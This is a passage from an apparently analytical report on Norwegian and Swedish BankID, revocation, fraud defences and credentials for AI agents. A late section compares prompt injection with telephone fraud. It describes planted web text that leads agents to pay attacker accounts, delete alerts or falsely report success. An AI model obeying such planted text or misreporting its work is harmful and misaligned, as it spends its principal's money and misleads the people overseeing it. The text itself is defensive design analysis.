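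AI agent credentials lack most of the institutions behind BankID, including a common rulebook and a state-approved assurance level. Otsuka and colleagues found that the companies selling agent credentials use incompatible formats and trust different authorities. Nobody has a recognised duty to check who is behind an agent, and no supervisor can downgrade an issuer that checks badly. An agent's owner also has no single way to block it across all services.

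Agents also lack anything like the history in the Swedish BankID app. An agent's actions leave traces with the company that runs it, each service it visits and any sub-agents, but the person it acts for may not have access to any of them. Many companies could not reconstruct what their own agents did either. A log of a shared key cannot show which agent used it, and Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat them as having their own identities.

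Resolving disputes requires a more detailed log than BankID's list of times and services. Glover, writing about insurance claims, wants every automated decision to be traceable to a specific agent, the delegation behind it and the evidence the agent had. If Ingrid's agent bought the wrong policy, she needs that evidence to find out whether the agent misread her request, the insurer's page was misleading, or an attacker had planted text there. But a log with this much detail will contain her emails and claims history, and someone has to store it safely for as long as the policy runs.

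Who writes the log also matters. An AI company's log of its agent would have the same weakness as Stø's own statement about a Norwegian login, except that the company may be the one at fault. *VET Your Agent* aims for records that outsiders can verify without trusting whoever hosts the agent, such as proof of what a website sent to the agent over an encrypted connection. Until such records are common, Loosemore's receipts are the practical option, because they come from the service and go straight to the person. Ingrid would get one from each insurer that did something for her agent, but she would have to put them together herself, and they would not show why the agent chose as it did.

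## Revocation: how access is withdrawn and how fast

If Ingrid wants to dismiss her agent, every service has to stop accepting it. Revocation means ending a credential or mandate before it expires. Banks do this routinely, mostly for people who have lost a phone.

Suppose Ingrid leaves her phone in a taxi, and the next passenger has watched her unlock it and type her BankID password. Under the Norwegian terms, the following happens:

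1. Ingrid notices that the phone is missing and tells her bank. The terms from Stø require her to do this immediately, and a suspicion is enough.
2. Stø blocks her BankID and confirms in writing that it has received her report and made the block.
3. Her certificate changes from valid to suspended or revoked in Stø's validation register. Suspension normally means that the certificate can become valid again.
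4. The passenger tries to log in to a lender. Stø obliges merchants to check validity every time, so the lender learns of the block and turns him away.
5. Ingrid gets a new BankID. Stø doesn't charge her for it unless there are special circumstances, such as repeated reports of the same kind.

Ingrid must report the loss "immediately", but the terms give Stø no deadline for the block. The written confirmation at least gives her a record of her report, which could help if she later disputes a loan.

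In Sweden, BankID sends a signed status response with the result of each login, so the service doesn't need to query the status separately. In both countries, a block should therefore stop new logins almost at once.

Blocking a BankID does not end a session that is already open. If the passenger logged in to Ingrid's insurer ten minutes before the block, the insurer has little reason to check her BankID again until the next login. He can keep reading her policies until the insurer ends the session or asks for a new approval.

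### Who can block, and how to get back in

Others besides Ingrid can have her e-ID blocked. The table combines the Norwegian and Swedish rules with one for Smart-ID, the Baltic app, from SK ID Solutions' *Certificate Policy for Qualified Smart-ID* (2026).

| Who starts the block | Grounds | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The holder | Loss, suspected misuse, or simply not wanting it any more | Norway, Sweden |
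| The issuer | Someone else can use it, a robot uses it, or the holder breaks the terms or will be unable to follow them | Norway |
| The operator | The holder has died or left the population register | Sweden |
| The system | More than five wrong codes in a row | Sweden |
| The banks jointly | Suspected fraud or attempted use of another person's BankID | Sweden |
| The office that handled the application | A mistake in the application | Smart-ID |

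In Norway, Stø can act on the ground that a holder is unable to follow the terms, before she has done anything wrong. For example, a relative's call might make the bank doubt that she can manage a BankID.

In Sweden, Finansiell ID-Teknik checks for a death whenever a holder's entry in the population register changes, so the check does not depend on relatives reporting it. An agent has no such entry, but its owner does, and a company register lists the company that runs it. A scheme could end mandates automatically when the owner dies or the company closes. Without such a rule, an agent could go on renewing a dead owner's subscriptions for months.

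In Norway, Stø may also block the BankID a company uses to connect to the service if that BankID goes unused for six months. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents, because people will probably forget about many of the agents they authorise, and a thief could exploit permissions their owners no longer use.

A Norwegian holder must receive notice of a block and can ask her bank why it happened and how to get it lifted. If she still disagrees, she must try to settle the matter with Stø before taking it to the Norwegian Financial Services Complaints Board. The terms set no time limit for lifting a wrongful block, and she cannot use BankID anywhere until it is lifted.

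A Swedish block is permanent, so the holder has to get a new BankID. This may be easy if she has a working code device from her bank, but it is impossible while she is on the banks' joint register. When a bank enters someone in the register, the banks can also block that person's existing BankIDs. The central system can refuse a new BankID by automated decision if the person's use of the old one looks suspicious.

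Norway's reversible block is the better model for agents. An agent's owner will often have only a vague suspicion that something is wrong, and will act on it sooner if she can undo the block the next morning.

### Lists, live queries and short lifetimes

The oldest way for a service to find out about a block is to check a revocation list, a signed file of cancelled certificates that the issuer publishes at intervals. The service can instead ask the issuer about one certificate at the moment of use. DanID's *Specification document for OCSP* (2011), written for Denmark's old NemID, explains that such a query gives a quick answer without downloading the whole list.

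An issuer can also make credentials expire so soon that it never needs to revoke them, as Norway does with its 15-minute signing certificates. According to the practice statement from Stø (2025), the system deletes the key straight after use, and Stø itself cannot revoke the certificate. Stø still publishes a revocation list every 24 hours because some validation software requires one, but the list for signers is always empty. Going without revocation is safe because the signer has just logged in with BankID, and a blocked BankID would have failed at login.

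| Method | How long a blocked credential may still work | If the issuer's server fails | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Until services fetch the next list | Services can use the last list | Which services fetch the list |
| Live query | Seconds | Services must refuse or take a risk | Which credential someone used, where and when |
| Short lifetime | Until it expires | Nobody can renew | When the holder renews |

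Live queries reveal little new about BankID holders, because the operator already handles every login. They would reveal more with verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a holder can show without contacting the issuer. *ShadowPath* (2026) describes how queries about one credential can expose a stable identifier, so its uses can be linked. An agent that visited fifty shops a day would give the issuer a detailed record of its owner's errands.

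Revocation lists can also leak information. In a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, each credential has a place in a long string of zeros and ones, and the issuer revokes a credential by changing its zero to a one. Because a service downloads the whole string, the issuer cannot tell which credential it is checking. But *CRSet* (2025) notes that the issuer still sees the service fetching the list, and that anyone can see every revocation the issuer makes. *ShadowPath* proposes that the holder look up the shared data herself and prove mathematically to the service that her credential has not been revoked, without revealing which one it is. This protects her privacy, but the proof is only as recent as the data it uses.

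A service also needs a rule for when it cannot get fresh revocation data. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed mandates, makes each checkpoint refuse an agent's actions once the checkpoint's data is older than a set limit. This also blocks legitimate actions during an outage. Stø aims to keep outages of status information for its signing certificates under 60 minutes. In a 60-minute outage, a checkpoint with a five-minute limit would refuse everything for 55 minutes. That is tolerable for shopping but not for an agent that orders someone's insulin, so the limit should depend on the action.

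### How much a thief or a faulty agent can spend

The damage before a block takes effect has a simple upper bound:

L ≤ min(C, r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃))

L is the loss, C is the cap on total spending, and r is the highest rate of spending. The time until someone notices is t₁, the time from then until the issuer blocks the credential is t₂, and the time until the last service stops accepting it is t₃. The numbers below are invented to show how the bound behaves.

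| Case | Rate per minute | Notice | Report | Spread | Rate × time | Cap | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen phone | 1,000 kroner | 120 min | 15 min | 1 min | 136,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Faulty agent, noticed in the evening | 200 kroner | 480 min | 2 min | 60 min | 108,400 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Faulty agent, alarm after a minute | 200 kroner | 1 min | 2 min | 60 min | 12,600 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
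| The same agent with live checks | 200 kroner | 1 min | 2 min | 1 min | 800 | 5,000 | 800 |

Ingrid takes 120 of the 136 minutes to notice that her phone has been stolen. An instant block once she noticed would remove only the other 16 minutes, or 16,000 kroner of the loss, whereas the cap removes 86,000. But the cap applies only to payments from her bank account, and a thief with her BankID can also sign for a loan from another lender, so BankID as a whole has effectively no cap (C).

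The faulty agent makes a 200-kroner purchase every minute. If Ingrid only looks in the evening, the agent has reached its cap after 25 minutes and the speed of the block makes no difference. If an alarm warns her after a minute, the slowest step is telling services about the block, because in this example they accept the agent's token for an hour without checking whether it has been revoked. If services check live, the loss stays below the cap, and the slowest step is Ingrid finding the right button.

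As with Ingrid's insurance purchases, the cap only works if someone keeps a running total. The bound also covers only financial losses. If the agent sends her medical records to the wrong address, the harm is done within the first minute.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) looks only at the time after a revocation. An agent that makes 100 requests a second can make 6,000 in a minute, compared with 60 for a person who makes one a second. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that took 100 actions in each time step. It took 6,000 unauthorised actions when its credential expired after 60 steps, 2,400 when the system checked on use, 500 when the issuer broadcast the revocation, and 50 when the credential was good for only 50 uses.

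These results follow almost directly from the simulation's formulas, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. The argument is still sound, because an agent that works faster uses up its 50 actions sooner and then has to ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses. But 50 small purchases count the same as 50 large bank transfers, so a limit on uses needs a limit on money as well.

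### Dismissing an agent without blocking its owner

Norway's holder terms offer no way to block only part of a BankID. An agent needs its own identity and its own off switch, and Ingrid may have several agents. South adds that when an agent is retired or someone may have taken it over, the organisation must revoke its current credentials and also delete its identity from every connected system, because otherwise the agent remains a possible way in.

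In *Mandato*, a principal revokes a mandate by signing a revocation that names it. The checkpoints receive the revocation and the log records it. The person's own credential is unaffected. A principal can also approve a refused action afterwards, and the system adds that approval to the log without changing the earlier entry.

Signing a revocation is difficult for someone who has lost her phone, since she needs the phone to sign. *Mandato* also lets someone in a supervising role revoke, and Ingrid's bank could take that role and act on a phone call. A scheme can reasonably demand less proof to end a mandate than to grant one, because a false revocation usually causes a day's inconvenience. The exceptions are mandates for agents that pay the rent or order medicine, since a spiteful former partner could do real harm by revoking them.

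Blocking Ingrid's BankID would not necessarily stop her agents either. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2's purchase mandates have their own expiry times, and agents are meant to use them outside the user's sessions. This helps if Ingrid has only lost her phone, because her grocery order still arrives.

A thief who gains use of a holder's phone could sign a mandate for his own agent within minutes, and that agent would keep its powers after the bank had blocked her BankID. The same attack could work with the mandate registers in Finland and Denmark if the thief named an accomplice instead of an agent. When a holder reports a theft, the scheme should therefore suspend every mandate signed since she last had control of the phone and let her confirm the genuine ones later.

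An e-ID operator could also block an independent issuer of agent credentials. Sweden's BankID blocks any service that uses its logins to issue a new method of identification, a practice it calls ID switching. Norway allows what it calls ID exchange only under an agreement with Stø. An issuer that has Ingrid log in with BankID and then certifies her agent's key might fall under either rule. The operator could stop the issuer from enrolling new customers, but the keys it had already certified would work until they expired or someone revoked them.

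### Agents that pass work on

Revoking one agent's permission should also revoke any permission it passed on to others. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that this is extremely hard, or even impossible, if services check tokens entirely offline. Offline checks are fast and work without the issuer, but the service can't learn that a token has been revoked. The paper suggests putting a reference to the parent token in each token, so that a service can check the whole chain back to the principal. If the principal revokes the first token, all the later ones fail, but each check needs a network query that slows the transaction.

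Revoking access is easier along a simple chain of agents, but agents often share helpers. Suppose Ingrid has a shopping agent and a travel agent that both use the same payment agent, which in turn uses a currency service run by another company. If she dismisses the shopping agent, the payment agent should keep working for the travel agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access. If G is the network of delegations and e is the one Ingrid withdraws, the agents to cut off are

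T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

reach(G) is the set of agents with an unbroken path of permissions from Ingrid, and the backslash means "except". T contains the agents that were connected to Ingrid only through the withdrawn delegation. In this case, the shopping agent is the only one.

Simpler methods cut off too much or too little. Cutting off everything below the shopping agent would also stop the payment agent, perhaps halfway through a trip. Cutting off only what one company can see would miss the currency service when it should be cut off too. If Ingrid dismisses both of the agents that authorised the payment agent at once, a system that handles each dismissal separately leaves the payment agent running with nobody's permission, because each time it counts the other agent's authorisation as still valid.

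The researchers replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agents. In 320 cases, cutting the whole branch would have stopped a shared agent that still had another valid parent, and their method kept the agent running in all of them. They did not cover how news of a revocation spreads, so the formula determines who should lose access but not how soon.

It also accepts any surviving path, which could go wrong if the travel agent belonged to Ingrid's husband. The payment agent would still have a valid path from him, but that should not let it spend her money. Each principal needs a separate network. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles this by recording whose permission each piece of work relies on. After a revocation, shared work can continue only if another person's permission is enough to support it.

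### Work that is already under way

Zhu and Wang were mainly concerned with work that continues after the agent that started it has stopped. Suppose Ingrid's agent has placed a hotel booking in a queue. She cancels the task and gets a confirmation, the program stops, and the issuer revokes the agent's token. The hotel's system may still complete the booking because it accepted the request before she cancelled.

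Their remedy first closes the old permission so that nobody can pass it on, then has every service install a fence that refuses anything still relying on it. In their tests, the late action still went through after cancelling alone and after closing the permission without a fence, but closing the permission and installing the fence together stopped it. The system reports success only when every service has accounted for its share, and treats a missing answer as "indeterminate". The design depends on services cooperating, so the system can never report success if it involves a hotel that provides no information about its queue.

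A service can confirm a revocation and still let forbidden actions through, even when every service has agreed to take part. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) split revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement, the receiver stores it, every checkpoint enforces it, and no forbidden action happens. In a test with eight checkpoints, they cut the link between one receiver and the four checkpoints it served. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 forbidden calls went through.

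The experimenters had assigned those 112 calls to the four cut-off checkpoints, so the share doesn't show how often this happens. The important finding is that the sender saw nothing wrong. The experimenters repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own next steps. With the link broken, it made 344 calls after the revocation and changed files or databases 145 times. With the link working, the checkpoints refused all 31 calls it tried. Stø's written confirmation to Ingrid has the same limit, since it confirms that Stø has blocked her BankID but not that every open session has ended.

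According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), revocation can stop new actions and help to cancel pending ones, but it cannot undo a payment or make a recipient forget what they have read. Zhou and Zhang describe a case where an agent sends an order, the connection drops and the user then revokes the permission. The revocation prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. They recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms the outcome, so that another agent does not buy it again.

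A waiting period before a transaction takes effect gives the owner time to revoke the agent's permission. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through an example on a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows in blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that cannot take effect for 64 blocks. Its owner revokes its permission 5 blocks later, and the revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it is in force at block 25 and the trade fails. The owner could have revoked as late as about block 43 and still stopped the trade, but block 50 would have been too late.

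Even without a blockchain, banks could use the same rule for agents, as long as the waiting period is longer than the slowest revocation. The delay would also apply to every legitimate payment, so it suits a first transfer to a new account better than a grocery purchase.

### Locked out of everything

BankID gives access to so much that blocking it is a severe penalty. A Norwegian whose BankID is blocked loses her logins to banks and public services, and she cannot sign documents with BankID, because signing begins with a login. Stø is the only issuer, so no other bank can give her a BankID on its own authority. A Swede may have a second BankID from another bank, which she can use instead unless the banks have put her on their joint register.

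Under Norway's robot clause, Stø can stop Ingrid's agent by blocking Ingrid herself. She then loses access to her bank account and health records because a shopping program logged in to an insurer. The threat may deter some people, but it gives everyone else a reason to hide their agents. If an operator could block the agent alone, it would have less reason to punish the person, and its customers would have less reason to hide their agents.

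Agent credentials that depend on BankID could make a lockout worse. If every agent stopped when Ingrid's BankID did, losing her phone could also leave her rent unpaid. A sensible compromise would let existing agents keep making payments they have made before, within their old limits, but give them no new powers until she has a working BankID again.

The same danger exists when a scheme blocks the company that runs the agents. If a developer has 200,000 customers, a block stops all their agents at once, though most have done nothing wrong. Speed matters when an attacker has taken over the developer's systems, but much less in a dispute about rules. Stø may block a company whose use of BankID could undermine confidence in the service, which is a vague ground for such a drastic step. A scheme for agents should reserve instant blocks for security emergencies and give developers notice, reasons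 and an independent appeal in other cases. Customers would also need time to move their mandates to another agent.

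## Fraud: how the schemes are attacked and defended

Blocking an e-ID helps only once somebody suspects fraud. In the most common kind of fraud, the holder suspects nothing because the fraudster has persuaded her to log in or approve the payment herself. BankID's keys and certificates work as designed throughout. Finanstilsynet's *Risk and vulnerability analyses 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Norway's financial regulator, describes attackers as "targeting people rather than technical systems" and adds that this can work where no technical weakness exists.

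### How fraudsters get to use an e-ID

Telephone fraudsters often begin by telling the victim about another fraud. In July 2026 the Oslo police warned that callers were telling older people, many of them women, that someone had defrauded them through their bank, according to Digi.no's *Politiet advarer*. The callers gave a name and a police station, and in several cases a case number. Such a caller may ask for BankID details or persuade the victim to move her savings to a "safe account" that the fraudster controls. Finans Norge's *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel* (2026), the Norwegian banks' review of fraud methods, says the money often goes first to a new account in the victim's own name, so that the bank does not notice, and then to the fraudster.

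The most common method in Sweden is now a text message that asks the victim to call a fake customer service number, according to Finance Sweden's *Hotbildsbedömning för Sveriges banker* (2026), the banks' yearly threat assessment. The person who answers may pretend to transfer her to her bank. Fraudsters can prepare well because anyone can look up a Swede's personal identity number, address and income online. Some also persuade the victim to install remote-control software, then set up money transfers on her computer and get her to sign them.

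A fraudster who tricks a holder into one login gets only one session, but if he gets a new BankID issued to his own phone, he can act as her until somebody blocks it. Swedish banks saw more thefts of this kind in 2025, and the thieves now work face to face. Having somehow learned the security code, they borrow a phone from a taxi driver or a young person in a bar and use it to issue a second BankID to their own phone. The two phones must be next to each other, so nobody can do this from abroad. The thief may then wait a long time before using the new BankID, to avoid detection by the bank's monitoring. The banks suspect that some customers knowingly took part.

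A partner or son can often use a person's BankID without tricking them. About one Norwegian in five had used someone else's BankID in the year before the NorSIS survey, mostly to help. If a helper later takes out a loan in that person's name, they may use the same code, in the same home and on the same phone as before, so the bank has little reason to react. Finans Norge also reports more cases of friends working together, where one reports a genuine payment as unauthorised to get the money back. A bank could avoid paying these false claims by rejecting every complaint, but it would then also turn away genuine victims, such as a woman whose husband borrowed in her name.

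The harm can go beyond money. Kjørven and colleagues describe criminals who use other people's e-IDs to change public registers, set up companies and claim benefits. At worst, the police investigate the holder or a court convicts her for something another person did in her name.

### What the loss figures count

Norway's latest figure for losses from account-transfer and payment-card fraud is 438 million kroner for the first half of 2026, according to Klar Tale's *Svindlere tok 438 millioner kroner på et halvt år* (2026), which reports Finanstilsynet's statistics. It includes losses to customers, banks and card issuers. The table compares it with earlier half-years. The first two figures come from Finanstilsynet's *Svindelstatistikk første halvår 2024* (2024). The third is the 2024 total of 1,227 million kroner, which Stø quotes from the regulator, minus the first-half figure.

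| Half-year | Losses in Norway (million kroner) |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 522 |
| First half of 2024 | 607 |
| Second half of 2024 | about 620 |
| First half of 2025 | a little under 438 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 558 |
| First half of 2026 | 438 |

Losses fell by 120 million kroner between the last two half-years and are well below their 2024 peak. But they are slightly higher than in the first half of 2025, so it is too early to call this a steady decline.

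Sweden's police estimate what fraudsters earn, which is a different measure. Their estimate covers all types of fraud, including investment and romance fraud, and they separate out telephone fraud.

| Year | All fraud in Sweden (billion kronor) | Telephone fraud (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6 | 345.7 |
| 2022 | 5.8 | 626.0 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 712.8 |
| 2024 | 6.3 | 428.1 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | 301.9 |

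The Norwegian table covers only payments, so the two tables don't show that Swedes lose several times as much as Norwegians. If a fraudster takes out a loan in someone else's name and the lender pays it straight into the fraudster's account, the loss may not appear in the Norwegian table at all. Both countries' figures also combine e-ID misuse with other fraud. Telephone fraud very often involves a BankID, but a thief with stolen card details may never have used one.

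Denmark's figure is narrower still, covering only money that fraudsters tricked people into sending through their online bank. B.T.'s *Færre er blevet narret til at sende penge til svindlere i 2026* (2026) reports that these losses came to 38 million Danish kroner in the first half of 2026, 16% less than before. The figure comes from the banks' association.

Norwegian banks and card issuers also stopped attempts worth about 1.3 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, roughly three quarters of all the money fraudsters tried to take. Cards made up 897 million of that. The share probably overstates the banks' success a little, since a thief whose card payment fails can try again, and each attempt may be counted separately.

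### Defences, and the evidence for each

Sweden first dealt with logins that a fraudster could start from anywhere. It introduced a new interface in May 2023 and ended the use of static QR codes in April 2025. The loss statistics cannot isolate the effect of either change, because telephone fraud peaked in the year the new interface came out, and the banks were introducing several other measures when the static codes ended.

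The evidence is strongest for those other measures. In May 2024 the Swedish banks presented a joint programme, to be in place by the end of 2025. It included limits on amounts, delays on payments, an option to require a second person's approval, a block on callers who fake a bank's phone number, and stricter common routines for issuing BankID. Each bank chose its own mix. Fraudsters' earnings from telephone fraud fell by nearly 60% between 2023 and 2025. The police mainly credit the programme, although prosecutions and work by the telephone companies also contributed.

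The number of reported telephone frauds hardly changed over the last two years. Police received 32,844 reports in 2025, and the average loss was about 9,200 kronor per report, the lowest since they began measuring it in 2017. Fraudsters were apparently deceiving about as many people as before but getting less from each. This suggests that the limits and delays reduced losses, since they work even when the customer believes the caller.

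Finance Sweden claims that the stricter issuing routines have practically ended unauthorised transactions involving newly issued Mobile BankIDs. This is the banks' own assessment, given without a count, and it is hard to reconcile with the growing number of thieves who borrow a phone to issue themselves a BankID. The claim may be true of remote fraud.

Norwegian banks point to the BankID app, which tells customers more clearly what they are about to approve. Finans Norge says only that wider use of the app may have contributed to the fall in losses in the first half of 2025, and nobody has measured its share. Clear text helps customers who read it before anyone has explained the transfer to them, but a fraudster on the phone will already have told them why it is necessary. If the first transfer goes to an account in the customer's own name, the text on the screen will also be accurate.

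Chip and face checks protect BankID activation, because a fraudster who knows only a password cannot scan the victim's passport or show her live face. Norwegians still lost hundreds of millions of kroner to other methods, so the "zero fraud" in Biometric Update's headline about this kind of check can describe only fraud during the check itself. The check also does not stop a genuine holder from logging in because a caller told her to, or a husband from using the BankID his wife activated properly.

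Norwegian telephone companies launched a shared "digital shield" in November 2024, which blocks scam calls before they reach customers. Losses fell from about 620 million kroner to under 438 million in the next half-year. The shield may have contributed, but the banks were improving their monitoring in the same months, and losses rose again in the second half of 2025 with the shield still in place. The shield also can't stop a victim from calling a number in a text message, although Telenor, Norway's largest phone company, blocks some fake messages as well.

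Loans need a different defence because the money isn't the victim's to begin with. Finans Norge's *Hvordan forebygge, avdekke og følge opp tilfeller av misbruk av BankID* sets out an industry norm for consumer loans and credit cards that people sign for with BankID. It is undated, but older than Norway's current Financial Contracts Act. It asks the lender to

1. verify the customer's phone number when the relationship starts,
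2. alert her at the verified number when an application comes in,
3. send a notice to both the old and the new address if someone changes her contact details,
4. check the national debt register on application and again before paying out,
5. pay only into an account in her own name, and as a rule not abroad, and
6. wait long enough before paying that she has a real chance to object.

The strength of these steps is that they assume somebody may already have signed in the holder's name, so they do not depend on BankID being secure. They help less when a woman's partner controls her phone and bank account. The norm is mainly about misuse by others, so it only indirectly covers a holder who is deceived into signing. It is not legally binding, but a lender that cannot document the steps should generally give up its claim on the holder if the steps might have prevented the loss.

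Fraudsters have adapted. Finans Norge reports that card fraud has grown as banks got better at stopping transfers. In Sweden, criminals have turned to younger victims and to businesses, where one successful fraud can bring in several hundred thousand kronor. In both countries they also go to people's homes, posing as police or bank staff, to take cards and valuables. Some Norwegian cases involve threats and force, and the banks compare them to robbery. Finance Sweden accepts that closing off other methods may increase this risk, so losses can fall while some crimes become worse for the victim.

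### Antisvindel 2.0: scoring every use of BankID

A bank can see its own customer's accounts, but only Stø sees her BankID at every service that accepts it. Its older system sent about 60,000 alarms a year to the banks, roughly one for every 17,000 uses, and analysed a transaction only after it was complete. BankID Antisvindel 2.0 is meant to react in time. It works like this:

1. The holder starts a login or a signature, and the relying party sends Stø extra data about it. The relying party may send nothing unless the holder has started one.
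2. The system compares the transaction with a profile of how she normally uses BankID.
3. It gives the relying party a risk score or an alarm. Stø can also show the holder more context in the app.
4. If the suspicion is strong enough, the system can stop the transaction before it goes through, or Stø can suspend or block the BankID.

The data a relying party must send depends on its type of business. Stø showed a full overview of the data to Finanstilsynet and Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, but did not publish it. The regulators discussed the scope of the data without assessing each item. This took place in a regulatory sandbox, where authorities advise a company on how the law applies to a new product. The project ran from April to November 2025, and Stø wrote the final report, dated 2 February 2026.

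Bank secrecy was the first obstacle to sharing customer information with Stø. Norwegian banks may share such information with other financial firms and payment providers to prevent fraud, but Stø is neither. The solution was to treat Stø as a contractor that needs the information to deliver a service to the bank, which means it does not count as an outsider. Only people who need the information may see it, and the duty of secrecy also applies to Stø.

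Stø concluded that under privacy law it is responsible for the personal data in the system, and that it may process the data because the law on trust services obliges an issuer to prevent misuse. That law does not mention fraud monitoring, so Stø is relying on its own reading of a general duty. A shop or bank that sends data needs its own legal basis. Stø suggests "legitimate interest", which requires each of them to weigh the need against the customer's privacy and document the result.

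The most sensitive data is about where people log in, because a login to a clinic, a church or a trade union can reveal things that privacy law specially protects. Stø believes that an exception for important public interests covers its own use of this data. Datatilsynet said only that it did not rule out a similar reading for the relying parties, and it left open whether they and Stø share responsibility for the data. The sandbox gave Stø a defensible position, but the company wants Parliament to write clearer rules.

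Stopping transactions in real time also makes mistakes more harmful, because a bank employee can dismiss a false alarm but an automatic stop takes effect at once. With about a billion uses a year, a system that wrongly stopped one in 10,000 would interrupt 100,000 genuine logins. Stø acknowledges that an error could delay access to vital public services. There is still a reasonable case for the system, since in telephone fraud the login itself looks normal and only the pattern around it can reveal the fraud. But its effect has not yet been measured, and the number of alarms is a poor guide to how many of them caught a fraud.

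### Deceiving a person and deceiving an agent

Prompt injection works like a fraudulent phone call. The attacker finds a person or agent with valid authority, poses as someone they should obey, and gets them to use that authority. The resulting signature is valid whether the attacker deceived an agent or an e-ID holder.

| | Caller and holder | Planted text and agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | Fear, trust and time pressure | The agent's difficulty in telling its principal's instructions from text it happens to read |
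| Cost of another attempt | Another conversation | Close to nothing |
| Reach of a trick that works | One victim at a time | Possibly every copy of the same agent |
| Who might interrupt | A relative, a bank employee, her own doubts | A program that checks limits, or a person it asks |
| Afterwards | Shame may keep her from reporting it | The agent may report that the task went well |

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

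P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Attempts on identical agents are not independent, because a text that fools one copy will probably fool many others, and one that fails will probably fail again. An attacker may therefore get nothing for weeks and then reach thousands of principals in an afternoon. The police figures can't be used to calculate a comparable rate for humans, because they count reports, not calls.

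An agent has some advantages, since it doesn't panic and a caller cannot keep it on the line for two hours. But telling it to be careful is like a bank's information campaign, and the Swedish experience suggests relying more on limits that still hold after the agent has been deceived. A cap on amounts, a delay before the first payment to a new account, and the norm's rule that loans be paid only into the holder's own account are all simple enough for an ordinary program to enforce.

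Some of the human defences need changing before they are used with agents. The loan norm relies on an alert to the customer's verified contact details. If her agent reads her messages, an attacker who controls the agent could have it delete the alert, so the alert has to go through a channel the agent cannot access. Requiring a second approver raises a similar problem. Finance Sweden warns that the second person at a company must check the payment and not sign out of habit. Two copies of the same agent would provide a weak check, because the same text would probably deceive both.

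Attackers can also combine the two methods. A caller who now asks the victim to transfer money to a safe account could instead ask her to authorise a "security assistant" that is his own agent. The mandate she signed would be valid, and it would give him the equivalent of a second BankID on his phone. An EU payment regulation that Finance Sweden expected in 2026 would help against one version of this, since it includes a cooling-off period after a customer raises a spending limit. The same delay would suit new mandates and higher caps on existing ones.

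### Scoring when automated use is normal

Antisvindel 2.0 looks for departures from a holder's habits. If she lets an agent log in with her BankID, it may do so from a data centre at four in the morning, at twenty insurers in ten minutes. At first the system should flag these logins, often wrongly. After some months her profile may include them, and then a fraudster who logs in from a data centre at that hour looks normal too.

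Banks have a similar problem with remote-control software, which is legal and has honest uses. They try to detect it from how the customer uses her computer and apps. An agent using the bank's website through her browser could easily produce the same signs, and the bank has no obvious way to block remote-controlled fraud without also blocking her agent. If agents also tripled the number of BankID uses and the old system kept raising alarms at the same rate, the banks would have 180,000 alarms a year to check instead of 60,000.

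Fraud scoring should work better for agents that have their own credentials. A scoring system has to infer a person's normal behaviour from her past, but an agent's mandate states what it is for, so a grocery agent that asks for a loan is suspicious even on its first day. Scoring can also compare copies of the same agent, which it cannot do with people. If 3,000 copies of a shopping agent suddenly start paying the same new account, somebody has probably planted a text telling them to, and whoever sees all 3,000 can stop them together.

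It is not clear who that would be. Stø sees logins across services but little of what happens inside them. A bank sees the payment but not the web page that caused it. The company behind the agent can see the page and the agent's steps, but only for its own product. Clearing companies, which settle payments between banks, have an overview that no single bank has, and Swedish banks have worked with them on a way to monitor transactions at that level. But they would see the money arriving at the account without knowing that agents had sent it.

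Banks in particular are losing information that could help them detect fraud. Finance Sweden says they have less to analyse when somebody else controls the app or the payment platform, and that payments through collective accounts hide the real recipient. Shopping agents add one more company between the customer and her bank. A second e-ID splits the information further, so the Swedish banks have asked the police to exchange information with them about how people use SverigeID.

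Pooling the data would meet the same legal obstacles as Antisvindel 2.0, and larger ones. An AI company is not normally a bank's contractor, so Stø's solution for secrecy would not automatically cover it. Its logs may also contain the customer's emails and health questions, which no fraud system needs. A narrower exchange seems more realistic. The agent's company would send the bank a warning with the address of the suspicious page and the account due to receive the money, and the bank would report back if it confirmed fraud. Stø's rule that data moves only while a login is in progress could be adapted to allow sharing only while a payment is in progress. Somebody would still have to receive warnings from competing AI companies, and those companies would have to tell each other within minutes that their agents had been deceived.

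## Who pays when an e-ID is misused

A fraudster who gets control of an e-ID usually empties an account, takes out a loan, or both. The loss falls on the holder, her bank, the lender or the issuer of the e-ID. Norway long had separate rules for payments and loans, so the same carelessness could cost a holder 12,000 kroner if the fraudster emptied an account, or several hundred thousand if the fraudster took out a loan.

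### What the issuer owes the services that rely on it

A Norwegian lender that pays out a loan on a false BankID signature can expect little from the issuer. Under the merchant terms, Stø compensates a merchant for direct losses that Stø causes by breaking the agreement, but only within these limits:

- at most 100,000 kroner per transaction
- at most one year's BankID fees, including VAT, for all the merchant's losses in a calendar year
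- nothing for indirect losses such as lost profit
- nothing for losses that a holder or an outsider causes by defrauding the merchant with a misused BankID

These limits fall away if Stø acts with gross negligence or intent. If a merchant pays F in fees and loses Lᵢ on each of several transactions, the most it can get in a year is

K = min(F, Σ min(Lᵢ, 100,000))

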